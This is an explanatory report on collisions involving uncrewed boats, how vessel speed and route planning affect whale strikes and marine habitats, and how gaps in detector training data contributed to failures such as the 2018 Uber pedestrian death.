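With the avoidance system off, nothing would make VICAR 602 turn away from a rower. Its controller had no penalty for hitting one, as in the bay crossing with no penalty for a collision. The five contributing factors the Coast Guard identified help to explain why no person compensated for the missing avoidance. They include the reduced crew, the rower's own lookout, and rowing routes that were already online.

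The observers had to notice the scull, judge that the two courses would meet, and then stop VICAR 602 or warn the rower. At 6 knots a boat moves about 3 metres a second. If the scull was coming from ahead at a similar speed, the gap shrank by about 60 metres every ten seconds. A small crew that also has to steer its own boat and follow the test could easily lose ten seconds.

The rowing routes would have been the easiest problem to deal with, because information about them existed before the test began. Anyone who had looked it up could have moved the waypoints, chosen other hours or told the club. VICAR 602 did not use this information because it was programmed only to loop between two points.

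How far the rower's lookout was to blame is more debatable. The lookout rule in the COLREGs covers rowing boats too, but rowers face backwards and see what is ahead only when they turn round. Rowing clubs and other river users accept this because the people in other boats are usually looking too. The rower could not rely on that with VICAR 602, and had no obvious way of knowing this. It seems fair to count the rower's lookout among the causes, but not to give it the same weight as a decision to run an uncrewed boat through rowing water with its avoidance system off.

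The test team may have had alternatives, such as telling the software to ignore one known vessel or keeping the escort farther away. *Solgenia*, the water taxi in Constance, begins to brake when it expects a gap of less than 40 metres, so an escort 100 metres away would not affect it, but VICAR 602's thresholds may have been much larger. An escort 100 metres away would also take longer to reach a swimmer or a rower in trouble.

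The accident also doesn't show that the system would have protected the scull if it had been on. A scull, like a kayak, sits low in the water and reflects little radar.

### Lake Erie: a craft that nobody could see

The uncrewed craft on Lake Erie belonged to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). It was a SeaTrac SP-48, 15.7 feet (4.8 metres) long and shaped like a surfboard. NOAA told WTOL, a Toledo television station, that researchers had positioned the craft on the Saturday evening and planned to guide it towards the shore on Sunday morning to take water samples and monitor harmful algal blooms.

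Until then the craft only had to stay where it was. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) describes the "adapted hold" mode it was in. The remote pilot sets a radius, in this case 150 feet (46 metres), and the craft returns to preset waypoints by itself if it drifts further than that. This simple objective depends only on the craft's position relative to the circle, and other traffic doesn't affect it.

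The craft's pilot was at home. According to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* (2026), its navigational cameras and video recording were off. The craft was about five nautical miles off Monroe, Michigan, on a route that larger recreational boats regularly use.

At about 19:12, an hour before sunset, a 45-foot (14-metre) motor boat travelling at about 20 knots (37 km/h) ran over the craft. The impact tipped the motor boat to one side and threw its operator to the deck, but the operator climbed back to the helm and stopped the engines. The wreck had jammed in the motor boat's starboard propeller pod, and the two vessels had to be towed in together.

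The motor boat's operator had minor injuries, and the boat needed repairs of about $100,000. The autonomous craft, worth about $186,000, was a total loss. WTOL reported that several agencies responded that Monday morning to an unknown craft stuck beneath a boat, before NOAA said whose it was. According to NOAA's incident log (2024), the Coast Guard was still asking that day for details of the craft's operations, lighting and collision avoidance.

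The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its report, MIR-26-32, on 27 October 2026. Its main finding was that the craft was hard to notice. About a foot (30 centimetres) of hull showed above the water, and the waves were three feet high, so they would often have hidden it. The motor boat was travelling at 20 knots, or about 10 metres a second. If its operator had seen the craft at 50 metres, they would have had about five seconds to recognise it and turn.

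Electronics would probably not have helped the boats that use this water detect the craft. The NTSB concluded that a fibreglass hull would return little radar signal. The Maritime Executive notes that AIS broadcasts would have revealed the craft, but the NTSB thought the recreational boats typical of the area were unlikely to detect it that way, according to Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* (2026). An AIS signal reaches only people who have a receiver and use it. The craft also had no means of making a warning sound.

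The motor boat's operator had six decades of boating experience and had taken safe-boating courses more than once. Swanson (2026), in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding*, reports that the operator never saw the uncrewed craft. The motor boat had its radar mast folded down and no AIS running, and the operator was not monitoring the VHF marine radio or a chart plotter. Swanson calls these operational shortcomings, although the regulations do not require a boat of that size to use radar, AIS or a plotter. An operator who did more than the rules required might have learned of the craft from AIS. The NTSB gave more weight to the craft's role, because the operator could not avoid something so hard to perceive.

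The NTSB also found that passive monitoring was not enough in an area full of recreational boats, and that the craft lacked the autonomy to make up for it because it "could not calculate decisions regarding navigation or operational action". Together, the software and the pilot did not keep a proper lookout.

A more attentive pilot might still have failed to avoid the motor boat. With the cameras off and no AIS signal from the boat, the pilot had little chance of knowing that it was coming. Even switched on, cameras a foot or so above the water would often have shown only the next wave. A pilot who did see the boat could not have sounded a horn, and a radio call would have gone unheard, so the only option would have been to drive the craft out of the way. This is probably why the NTSB asked NOAA both for closer monitoring and for craft that other boaters can detect.

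### The North Sea: an investigation without published findings

The North Sea collision happened at 12:13 in the Greater Gabbard wind farm, 25 nautical miles east of Felixstowe. *Iceni Legend*, a 22.4-metre vessel that carries technicians to wind turbines, was heading to a turbine. X18, an uncrewed craft 4.58 metres long and weighing 840 kg, was doing an underwater survey. XOCEAN operated 31 such craft, including X18, according to the trade publisher Riviera.

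Most of the public facts come from the *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) by the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB). *Iceni Legend*, which had six people aboard, was damaged at the port bow and took in water, but got back to port without help, and nobody was hurt. X18 sank, and its wreckage is still on the seabed. MAIB lists the point of contact on X18 as its starboard side, so *Iceni Legend*'s bow appears to have run into the side of the smaller X18.

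The interim report gives facts but no causes. MAIB published it in September 2026 because its full report would miss the 12-month deadline. By then MAIB had finished investigating and was drafting the full report, which still needed a 30-day consultation. No final report had appeared by early December 2026. MAIB has considered, among other things, the conditions on the day, whether the two vessels could see and communicate with each other, and the rules for uncrewed vessels. It has not yet said what sensors X18 carried, whether the vessel could avoid traffic, or who was monitoring it.

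The conditions were good apart from the light. MAIB recorded clear skies, a 10-knot wind, half a metre of swell and the sun "low in the sky". At midday in September the sun there is almost 40 degrees above the horizon, lower than in summer but far from setting, and nearly due south. *Iceni Legend* had sailed from Lowestoft, to the north, so if it was coming straight from port, the sun would have been more or less ahead. But it may equally have been moving between turbines, and MAIB has not published its course or speed.

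An anonymous account of what seems to be the same accident supports the glare explanation. *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel*, from CHIRP, a British programme that collects confidential safety reports, does not name the vessels. It describes a crew transfer vessel near a wind farm that was steaming into the sun's reflection and did not see a low-lying uncrewed craft, which sank at once.

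CHIRP criticises the crew. It notes that uncrewed vessels must transmit on AIS, questions whether the crew was watching radar and AIS as well as looking out of the window, and says that a vessel heading into such glare should slow down. It also suspects that familiarity with the wind farm and the time pressure of offshore transfers contributed, but accepts that the craft may have been hard to spot on radar.

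This account needs more caution than an official finding because CHIRP works from submitted reports and has not investigated the accident as MAIB has. CHIRP gives the main cause as environmental factors in one place and the crew's failure to detect the craft in another. It also deals almost entirely with the lookout on the crewed vessel. Whether anyone was keeping a lookout on X18's behalf, and what that person could see, matters just as much but has not yet been published.

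### What the collisions have in common

| | Baltimore | Lake Erie | North Sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned task | Loop between two waypoints at 6 knots for 72 hours | Stay within 150 feet of a set position | Underwater survey |
| What the craft could sense | Its position; the anti-collision system was off | Its position; the cameras were off | Not yet published |
| Was avoidance available? | Fitted but switched off | No | Not yet published |
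| Who was watching the craft | Reduced crew in a nearby boat | Pilot at home, passively | Not yet published |
| Lookout on the other vessel | Rower, whose lookout was a contributing factor | Operator, with radar and AIS not in use | Crew, possibly facing glare |
| Harm done | Scull destroyed; rower jumped clear | One minor injury; craft destroyed; $100,000 damage to the boat | Craft sunk; hull damage and flooding, with six people aboard |

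The uncrewed boat ran into somebody only in Baltimore. On Lake Erie, a motor boat ran over the craft while it was barely moving, and the damage in the North Sea suggests something similar happened there. Much of the concern about autonomous boats is that they will fail to detect a swimmer or a rower, but a boat that other people cannot see is also dangerous, even when it does exactly what its operator wants. The North Sea collision, with an 840 kg craft, flooded part of a passenger-carrying vessel 25 miles from shore.

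The COLREGs rely on lookouts on both boats. When two boats approach each other, either crew can usually prevent a collision even if the other makes a mistake. Suppose each crew fails to notice the other boat in one encounter out of 100. If the failures are independent, both crews fail in one encounter out of 10,000. If one boat has no lookout, the rate rises to one in 100, even though the crew of the other boat is no more careless than before.

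Glare and high waves can hide two boats from each other at the same moment, so real failures are not independent and having two lookouts helps less than in the example. An uncrewed craft with a hull a foot high removes one lookout and is also easier for the remaining one to miss.

Human lookouts often fail. Boating Industry's *Coast Guard Reports Lowest-Ever Three-Year Fatality Figures* (2026) lists operator inattention and improper lookout among the five main contributing factors in US recreational boating incidents in 2025. An operator who sends out a craft that cannot give way is therefore depending on bystanders to keep a proper lookout, when people often fail to do so and these bystanders do not know that the operator is depending on them.

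### Naval drone boats and a capsized survey vessel

Two incidents during US Navy tests in 2025 are less well documented. Reuters obtained videos of the more serious collision, off California in July, and its report appears in TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*. One drone boat stalled unexpectedly. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another drove into its starboard side, went over the deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the moving boat as approaching at high speed. Nobody was aboard either boat.

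A few weeks earlier, a support boat was towing another autonomous boat when the towed boat suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat. The support boat's captain went into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. Four people familiar with the matter gave Reuters this account.

An anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both incidents came from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and another supplier's autonomy software. The Navy and the boats' manufacturers declined to comment, and no investigators have published findings. The video makes the collision hard to dispute, but the explanation for both incidents comes only from this source.

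If that explanation is right, this was a different kind of failure from the Baltimore and Lake Erie cases, where the boats operated as they had been set to. Speeding up while under tow does not serve any sensible version of the boat's task, and a better objective would not have stopped it. The people nearby would have needed a reliable way to cut the power.

Another CHIRP report, *Unmanned survey vessel (USV) capsizes*, describes an uncrewed vessel that capsized in a busy area of water on its way home. Its marine team had been worried about worsening weather, but managers under commercial pressure extended the mission beyond the vessel's planned limits. The report mentions no collision or injury, though a drifting wreck is a hazard to anyone nearby. CHIRP says that the operations team understood the risk and the commercial team did not, and asks whether the managers accepted more risk because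 nobody was aboard.

### Did any of these boats trade a person's safety for speed?

None of these cases is a documented example of an optimiser sacrificing someone's safety to arrive sooner. VICAR 602 was travelling at a modest fixed speed between fixed points, and the SeaTrac was meant to stay in one place. Neither is known to have compared routes or weighed a delay against a risk. X18 might have carried more elaborate software, but MAIB has not suggested that its choice of path was at fault.

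In Baltimore, the test team gave up collision avoidance for an undisturbed test, and in the capsize, managers gave up a safety margin for more survey work. In both cases somebody could see the benefit, while the harm fell partly on others who had no say. These decisions resemble those of a software planner with too small a penalty for harm, but the remedies differ. Changing the weights in VICAR 602's software would not have helped while the avoidance system was off, whereas a rule against running the test without an adequate watch might have prevented the collision.

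It is less clear that anyone made a trade-off in the Lake Erie case. The Maritime Executive does not report why the cameras were off. It is plausible that the operators wanted to save power or data on a small research craft, or that they assumed little could happen to it while it was stationary.

The lack of such a case is weak evidence about the safety of optimisers, because few boats yet plan their own routes around other traffic. The two American accidents involved boats that only followed waypoints, so they are a poor guide to what a fleet of fast water taxis would do if its planners penalised collisions as lightly as some published reward functions for cars do.

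The three cases also provide little evidence about how well collision avoidance software works, because there was none on Lake Erie, it was off in Baltimore, and it is unknown whether X18 had any. They don't show that such software fails to protect rowers, or that it would have protected this rower.

### How often does this happen?

Within 14 months, a test team, a government laboratory and a commercial survey company each lost or damaged something in a collision. These three cases show that such accidents happen to quite different operators, and that a craft can be dangerous without being fast, since one was almost stationary.

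These incidents are not enough to calculate a rate, because the authorities do not fully know how many hours uncrewed boats spend on the water or how many other vessels they meet. In MarineLink's *Coast Guard Issues Notice on Unmanned Vessels*, the US Coast Guard says it has found several uncrewed operations in and near the approaches to major West Coast ports that nobody had coordinated with the local port authorities. It strongly recommends that operators give notice.

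Even if the boats' operating hours were known exactly, the collision rate would be uncertain. If collisions occur independently and at a steady rate, a count of three is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over the same period. If the boats had worked for 100,000 hours in total, for example, the true rate could be anywhere from one collision in about 160,000 hours to one in 11,000. An operator planning a single survey might accept the lower rate but not the higher one.

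The count is also doubtful. Official investigators tend to look at collisions that destroy something, and near misses do not enter the accident record. VICAR 602 may have passed close to other rowers during its test without anyone writing it down. There is also a bias in the other direction, because a collision with a drone boat is more likely to make the news than one between two ordinary motor boats.

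Figures for ordinary boats give a sense of scale, but they can't show whether uncrewed boats are more likely to collide, because nobody has published what share of boats in use are uncrewed. The Coast Guard counted 3,890 recreational boating incidents in the United States in 2025, with 568 deaths and 2,119 injuries. Collisions with vessels or objects, including groundings, made up 43% of the incidents, or about 1,670. There were two investigated collisions with uncrewed boats in American waters in 2024. If one in 10,000 boats in use were uncrewed and each spent as long on the water as the others, two collisions a year would make them about 12 times as likely as an ordinary boat to be in one. If one in 100 were uncrewed, they would be about eight times less likely.

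## How can a time-saving route harm marine life and habitats?

A boat taking a fast, direct route can hit whales, turtles and manatees, tear up seagrass, erode banks and add to underwater noise. The best way to prevent each harm depends on whether speed, location or draught (how deep the boat sits in the water) causes most of it. Almost everything researchers know about these harms comes from vessels steered by people.

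### How a boat hits an animal

Models of whale strikes multiply four factors:

expected deaths = encounters × P(whale at hull depth) × P(no avoidance) × P(strike is lethal)

The number of whales killed by vessels depends on how often vessels and whales meet, whether the whale is shallow enough to be hit, whether the collision is avoided, and whether the strike is fatal. *High mortality of blue, humpback and fin whales*, a study of the US West Coast, uses the first three factors to estimate collisions. *Vessel strike encounter risk model informs mortality risk* (Blondin, Garrison and colleagues, 2025) includes all four for North Atlantic right whales. Location largely determines the number of encounters, and a vessel's draught determines how deep the danger reaches. Speed mostly affects whether a collision is avoided and whether a strike is fatal.

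The West Coast model assumes that tankers and cargo ships almost never avoid a whale, because their crews see poorly close to the ship and the ships respond slowly. The whales' behaviour is less certain, so the model uses several rates for how often they avoid a collision, including 55% and zero. Right whales may be nearer the low end, since Nowacek and colleagues found in 2004 that they did not respond to approaching vessels or to recordings of vessels.

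When a vessel hits a whale or dolphin, the hull can break bones and bruise tissue, and the propeller and rudder can cut the animal. *Pathologic findings and causes of death of stranded cetaceans* attributes 24 of 224 deaths among whales and dolphins stranded in the Canary Islands to vessel collisions.

Turtles and manatees are smaller and often live in shallow water, so small, fast boats are a bigger danger to them. A fast boat gives an animal less time to dive, and in water barely deeper than the boat, the animal has no room to dive. A careful driver only partly reduces the risk, since Laist and Shaw reported in 2006 that people driving small boats could not consistently detect and avoid manatees.

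### Seagrass, shorelines and noise

A propeller that touches a seagrass meadow cuts the leaves and digs out the roots, leaving a bare channel that can take years to close. The damage depends on the boat's draught and the depth of the water. A boat that draws 0.8 metres can cross a meadow under 1.5 metres of water at high tide without touching it, but when the tide has fallen by 0.8 metres, the same route drags the propeller through the bottom. Slowing down doesn't help and may make the damage worse, because a light boat that skims the surface at speed sinks at the stern as it slows.

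Wakes erode banks and can flood the nests of birds that breed near the waterline. A wave's energy rises with the square of its height, so a wake twice as high brings four times the energy to the shore. Speed is the main cause of large wakes, but a skimming boat makes its largest wake at a middling speed, just before it starts to skim, and a badly chosen speed cap could keep it at that speed. Wakes matter more in narrow, sheltered channels, where natural waves seldom reach the banks. Whether a boat scares resting seals or birds depends largely on how close it passes.

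Ships also get noisier as they go faster, mainly because bubbles form and collapse around the propeller. The Marine Mammal Commission (2026), a US government agency that advises on protecting these animals, notes that underwater noise contributes to poorer health in whales. Sound travels for kilometres under water, so moving a route a few hundred metres does little to reduce the noise that reaches them, and slowing down works better.

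### Speed and the chance that a strike kills

The best-known estimate of how speed affects lethality is by Vanderlaan and Taggart (2007), in *Vessel Collisions with Whales*. They started from 294 published records of vessels striking large whales and kept the 47 that gave both the vessel's speed and the whale's injury. They counted a strike as lethal if the whale died or was severely injured, on the assumption that severely injured whales die later. They then fitted a curve to the results:

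P(lethal) = 1 / (1 + e^(4.89 − 0.41 × speed in knots))

The formula gives a 31% chance of death at 10 knots and 92% at 18 knots. Each extra knot multiplies the odds of death by about 1.5, and the chance of death rises fastest between 8.6 and 15 knots. Estimates at low speeds are uncertain because there were few strikes at those speeds. At 8 knots the estimate is 17%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 60%.

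A slower ship also spends longer among the whales. Vanderlaan and Taggart modelled this for a 125-metre ship crossing a square kilometre that contains one swimming whale. By their formula, slowing from 18 to 10 knots raises the chance of an encounter from about 16% to 18%. If every encounter ended in a strike, the whale's chance of dying would still fall from 15% to under 6%.

Garrison, Lisi and colleagues (2025) used a larger dataset in *The effects of vessel speed and size on the lethality of strikes*, which allowed them to test whether vessel size matters. They reviewed 291 cases from US waters and could determine the outcome for 201 whales, 80 of which died or were severely injured. They compared 35 statistical models and chose one based on speed, vessel length and species.

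When a ship longer than 108 metres struck a whale, the chance of killing it was about 80% or more at every speed above 5 knots, except for humpbacks. Speed affected the risk of death more when the vessel was smaller. Garrison and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found low lethality at low speeds partly because many of the slow vessels in the records were also small.

A simple calculation shows why size matters. If a vessel of mass M, moving at speed v, hits a stationary whale of mass m and pushes it along, the whale is suddenly moving at

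v × M / (M + m)

The average whale in the data that Vanderlaan and Taggart used weighs about 39 tonnes. In a simple collision formula, a 39-tonne boat would accelerate a whale of that weight to half the boat's speed, and a 50,000-tonne ship would accelerate it to almost the ship's full speed. The formula ignores the water and the shape of the bow, but detailed collision models show the same trend. It also doesn't account for propeller cuts.

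Humpbacks died or were severely injured in about 22% of strikes on both coasts, compared with 71% to 78% for other species. Humpbacks may react to boats more than other species do, or the records may include many gentle collisions with whale-watching boats. Two-thirds of the 201 whales were humpbacks, so averaging over all species would make strikes look less deadly than they are for right whales.

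The two studies support slightly different limits. A 10-knot cap makes a strike by a small or medium vessel easier to survive. With a container ship, most of the benefit must come from preventing the strike, either by keeping the ship away from whales or by giving both more time to react.

### Where ships and whales meet

People rarely see a vessel strike a whale, and the carcass often sinks or drifts away. For blue whales in the eastern North Pacific, Garrison and colleagues cite a model estimate of about 18 deaths a year from strikes, compared with 0.8 detected strikes. Researchers therefore map where strikes are likely.

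Nisi, Welch and colleagues (2024), in *Ship collision risk threatens whales across the world's oceans*, made the first global map of collision risk for blue, fin, humpback and sperm whales. They divided the ocean into squares one degree across and used 435,370 records of whale locations to model how much each species uses each square. They measured traffic using Automatic Identification System (AIS) tracks from 175,960 large ships, weighted by speed. They then multiplied the traffic score by the whale score to get the risk in each square.

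Ships used 92% of the map squares in the four whale species' ranges. Nisi and colleagues defined hotspots as the 1% of squares with the highest strike risk for each species. Fewer than 7% of hotspots had any measure to reduce strikes, whether mandatory or voluntary. Mandatory measures covered about 0.5% of blue whale hotspots and no fin or sperm whale hotspots. Speed limits over another 2.6% of the ocean's surface would cover every hotspot, and at least 95% of hotspots lie in waters where a single country controls marine resources.

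The scores rank places by risk and don't count deaths. The model had few recent sightings for some waters, including those off China and Japan. Each one-degree square spans about 60 nautical miles from north to south, which is too coarse for choosing a course into a harbour. The map also leaves out ships under 300 gross tons, so it is of little use for finding where small uncrewed boats are a danger.

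### What a slow zone costs

Suppose a ship has to cross 30 nautical miles of whale habitat. This takes 3 hours at 10 knots and 1 hour 40 minutes at 18 knots. A planner that scores only time will choose 18 knots however many whales there are, because slowing down adds 80 minutes and improves nothing it scores.

Adding a penalty for killing a whale changes this only if the penalty is very large. Suppose one crossing in 10,000 strikes a whale at either speed. By Vanderlaan and Taggart's formula, slowing down reduces the risk of a death by 0.6 in 10,000. As in the bay crossing with the bathers, the penalty multiplied by the reduction in risk has to outweigh the time saved, so it must be about 1.3 million minutes, or two and a half years of ship time, per whale. For a very large ship it would have to be higher still, because slowing down does less to make a strike survivable.

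Including energy use in the planner's objective would help marine life, but only as a side effect. Over a fixed distance, a ship's energy use rises very roughly with the square of its speed, so the slow crossing uses about 70% less. A planner that weighs time against energy, like the one on *Solgenia*, might therefore slow down. But it would slow down just as much where there are no animals to protect, and a customer in a hurry could give time more weight again.

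### How ecological limits enter a route planner

If designers limit where or how fast the boat may go, they don't have to assign a numerical value to harming a whale. They can set such limits in four ways.

A *closed area* is a part of the chart that the route planner can't use. This suits seagrass, which a boat in shallow water can damage at any speed. Software can combine the depth chart with the tide table to close a meadow only when the water is too shallow. A *speed cap* leaves the area open but limits the speed inside it. A *seasonal map* switches closed areas and caps on and off by date. The US right whale rule works this way, with a 10-knot limit in designated areas along the East Coast during the months when whales usually pass. But the map is based on sightings from before 2008, and the whales have since changed where they go.

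Live detections can fill some of the gaps. On 28 June 2026, for example, a listening buoy off Martha's Vineyard detected right whales, and NOAA asked vessels to avoid the area or keep to 10 knots until 13 July, according to *New right whale slow zone established southwest of Nantucket through July 13*. These American zones are voluntary, but in some shipping lanes Canada imposes a mandatory speed limit for 15 days after a detection. If bad weather grounds the survey aircraft, the limit applies until a flight finds no right whales. A route planner could likewise slow the boat whenever its whale data is out of date.

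A route planner that minimises travel time will look for the fastest way to satisfy a speed limit. With a 10-knot cap in the 30-mile zone, going round at 18 knots is faster if the detour adds less than 24 miles. The detour helps the whales if there are none outside the zone, but it may take the ship through another, unmapped feeding ground. A fixed arrival time can instead lead a ship to slow down in the zone and speed up outside it. On a 300-mile voyage at 18 knots, the ship can still arrive on time by doing almost 20 knots everywhere else.

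### Can sensors find the whales?

An autonomous ship could also try to detect whales itself. Kirsch, Weber and Adams (2025), in *Technology Readiness Levels (TRL) for North Atlantic Right Whale Detection*, rated the available methods for the US government on a scale from 1 (basic research) to 9 (routine use).

| Method | Detecting right whales | Helping one vessel avoid them | Guiding slow zones |
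|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater listening | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Thermal camera | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Ordinary camera | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Radar | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Lidar | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Radar and lidar, which many autonomous boats rely on to detect other vessels, have the lowest ratings for detecting whales. A boat with a good record of avoiding ferries may therefore be poor at detecting whales.

Thermal cameras pick up the warmth of a whale's body or breath, so they work in the dark but only when the whale is at the surface. In ideal conditions they can detect a whale 3 to 6 km away. In wind, rain, fog or rough seas the reliable range can drop to 1 km or less, which a ship covers in under two minutes at 18 knots. In trials by Leaper and colleagues, cited by the Marine Mammal Commission, a large cruise ship at normal speed could not take effective action for whales detected less than 1 km ahead.

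The cameras' software also mistakes birds, small boats and waves for whales, so a person often has to check each alert. On an uncrewed vessel, that person would be ashore, and checking would take up some of the two minutes.

Listening devices can detect right whales from several kilometres away, and in some settings from a few dozen kilometres. They work best on buoys and slow underwater gliders, because the noise of water rushing past a moving hull drowns out the calls. They detect only whales that call, and mothers with calves are very quiet in their winter waters off the south-eastern United States. The method therefore works worst for the whales whose loss would harm the species most.

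WhaleSpotter, which sells thermal camera systems, says its product reduces the risk of whale strikes by 90–99%. Its detections rose from 78 in 2019 to almost 130,000 in 2025, which shows that ships use the system but not how many strikes it prevented. Kirsch and colleagues knew of no documented study in which a vessel used an onboard sensor to detect a whale and then actively avoided it. *Effectiveness of surface-based detection methods for vessel strike mitigation* (Baille and Zitterbart, 2022) found in computer simulations that onboard detection and protected zones together gave more protection than either alone. It also concluded that detection range would have to improve before the largest container ships could benefit.

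### Do ships obey speed limits, and do the limits work?

In the 2018–2019 season, 81% of traffic complied with the mandatory American speed limits, according to a government assessment that the Marine Mammal Commission summarises, but few vessels slowed down in the voluntary zones. In a pilot project in Massachusetts, 63% of speeding ships slowed down after receiving an automatic AIS message from shore. California's voluntary programme, which offers financial rewards and public recognition, reached 85% cooperation in 2025.

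Vessel strikes killed ten right whales in the decade before the 2008 rule and four in the decade after. The drop is encouraging, but the numbers are small. If the true rate had stayed the same, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about 18% of the time. Recorded serious injuries rose from two to four between the two decades, and lesser ones from 13 to 24. Whales may have survived strikes that would once have killed them, or observers may have been looking harder. The stronger argument for the rule is that the fall in deaths agrees with the evidence on how vessel speed affects the chance that a strike is fatal.

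Speed limits have not ended the deaths. Between 2020 and 2025, observers detected 22 strikes on right whales in US waters, six of them fatal, according to Maine Public's *New England Aquarium pens letter opposing changes to vessel speed limit* (2026). The Commission estimates that the population can bear 0.7 human-caused deaths a year. The rule doesn't cover most boats shorter than 65 feet (19.8 metres), although these accounted for five of the 12 lethal strikes documented between 2008 and 2022. In 2021 a 54-foot fishing boat travelling at about 21 knots killed a calf off Florida and seriously injured its mother.

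### The American rule in late 2026

The 10-knot limit is still in force, but the government is considering replacing it. In a Federal Register notice (2026) on 4 March, NOAA's fisheries service proposed to explore "alternative management areas" and technology for avoiding strikes in place of the seasonal limits. NOAA had received 135,329 comments when the consultation closed in June. On 17 September President Trump signed an executive order that directs NOAA to use whale-avoidance technology but leaves the rule in place. Viking, a yacht builder that has lobbied for the change, expected a formal proposal by December, according to Boating Industry's *Executive Order Adds Momentum to Vessel Speed Effort* (2026). News coverage up to 3 December did not report one, and any proposal would still have to go through public comment.

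Viking argues that technology can protect whales without restricting boaters unnecessarily. The Marine Mammal Commission wants to keep the rule until alternatives have been shown to protect right whales better. When NOAA issued the rule in 2008, it said it would accept technology as a substitute only if it protected whales at least as well, and detection systems have not yet met that test. The stakes are high because so few right whales remain. Global News' *Strong calving season provides glimmer of hope for endangered right whales* reports a preliminary 2025 population estimate of 382, down 2%, although 24 calves were born in the latest season.

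### Would autonomous vessels be better or worse for whales?

Neither Vanderlaan and Taggart nor Garrison and colleagues analysed autonomous vessels separately, so their results cannot show whether one has struck a whale or how often that might happen. A 200-metre ship steered by software is as deadly as one steered by a captain, because the physics of a collision is the same.

A small survey craft such as X18, the 840 kg vessel that sank in the North Sea, is unlikely to break a whale's bones in a collision, because it would bring a 39-tonne whale to only about 2% of the craft's speed. Its propeller could still cut the whale. Whales may also endanger the craft. *Summary of Reported Whale-Vessel Collisions in Alaskan Waters* lists 15 collisions in which humpbacks struck boats that were anchored or drifting, as a survey craft might be while holding its position.

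Software could obey speed limits more reliably than crews do. A planner with a 10-knot cap will always keep to it, even when the boat is late, while about a fifth of traffic in the mandatory zones did not. But someone has to enter the cap, and the law often doesn't require one. The American rule starts at 65 feet, and the uncrewed boats in the three investigated collisions were all far shorter. Operators of boats that size can choose whether the planner slows down for whales.

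## Why must training data cover the people, objects and conditions a vehicle will meet?

A collision penalty protects only the people the perception system detects. Most perception systems learn what to detect from examples, so those examples largely determine which people the vehicle can avoid.

### How a detector learns

People draw a box around each object of interest in recorded images or laser scans and label it with a category from a fixed list, such as car, pedestrian or cyclist. A neural network, whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers, then produces its own boxes and categories for the same recordings. A training program measures how far these are from the human labels, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this many times.

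In use, the detector gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the vehicle ignores boxes that score below a threshold. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, found that the detector ALFNet missed 7% of pedestrians with no threshold and 61% with a threshold of 0.75. With a lower threshold, a detector finds more people but also produces more false alarms, and braking for every false alarm endangers the traffic behind.

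Training treats everything without a labelled box as background. If fallen ladders appear in the images but "ladder" is not on the list of classes, the network learns to ignore ladders. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) describes everything outside the list as invisible to such a detector. The detector may also mistake an unlisted object for a listed one. Raising the confidence threshold does not reliably remove these errors, because detectors with fixed lists are often overconfident about unknown objects, as *LOC* (2025) notes. Most deployed detectors still have a fixed list, according to *Beyond Known Objects* (2026), which lists road debris, fallen cargo and temporary construction materials among the omissions.

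The category also affects how the vehicle predicts the object's movement. Prediction software usually predicts that a car will follow its lane and that a pedestrian may cross it, so a wrong category can produce a wrong predicted path even if the box is in the right place.

### Four gaps in coverage

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system was trained on and what it meets in use. For a detector, it helps to separate four gaps because they need different remedies.

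| Gap | What the training data lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted category | Any label for the object | A kayak, if the list has only ships and buoys |
| Rare category | Enough labelled examples | A pushchair |
| Unfamiliar appearance | Examples that look like this one | A person pushing a bicycle |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Examples in this light, weather or place | A pedestrian at night, if most images show daylight |

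*Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023, since updated) compares how well detectors find common and rare objects in nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes. Common categories have more than 50,000 labelled objects, and rare ones have fewer than 5,000. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding objects without raising false alarms. A 2026 detector that combines cameras and lidar scored 79.8 on common categories and 9.2 on rare ones.

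The standard nuScenes test hides this gap because it leaves out pushchairs and debris, and merges adults, children, construction workers and police officers into one pedestrian category in which adults dominate. When Ma and colleagues trained an older lidar detector on every category separately, it scored 0.1 on children and 0.1 on pushchairs. The detector may have found many more children but labelled them as adults, which this score counts as an error. Ma and colleagues consider that mistake much less serious than missing the child, and propose a second score that gives partial credit for it.

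### The death of Elaine Herzberg

At 21:58 on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no pedestrian crossing. The car was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) with a safety operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software computed.

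| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
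| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software discarded an object's past positions whenever it reclassified the object. Without those positions, it could not detect that she was moving sideways, so it treated her as stationary. When her category stayed the same for a moment, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do.

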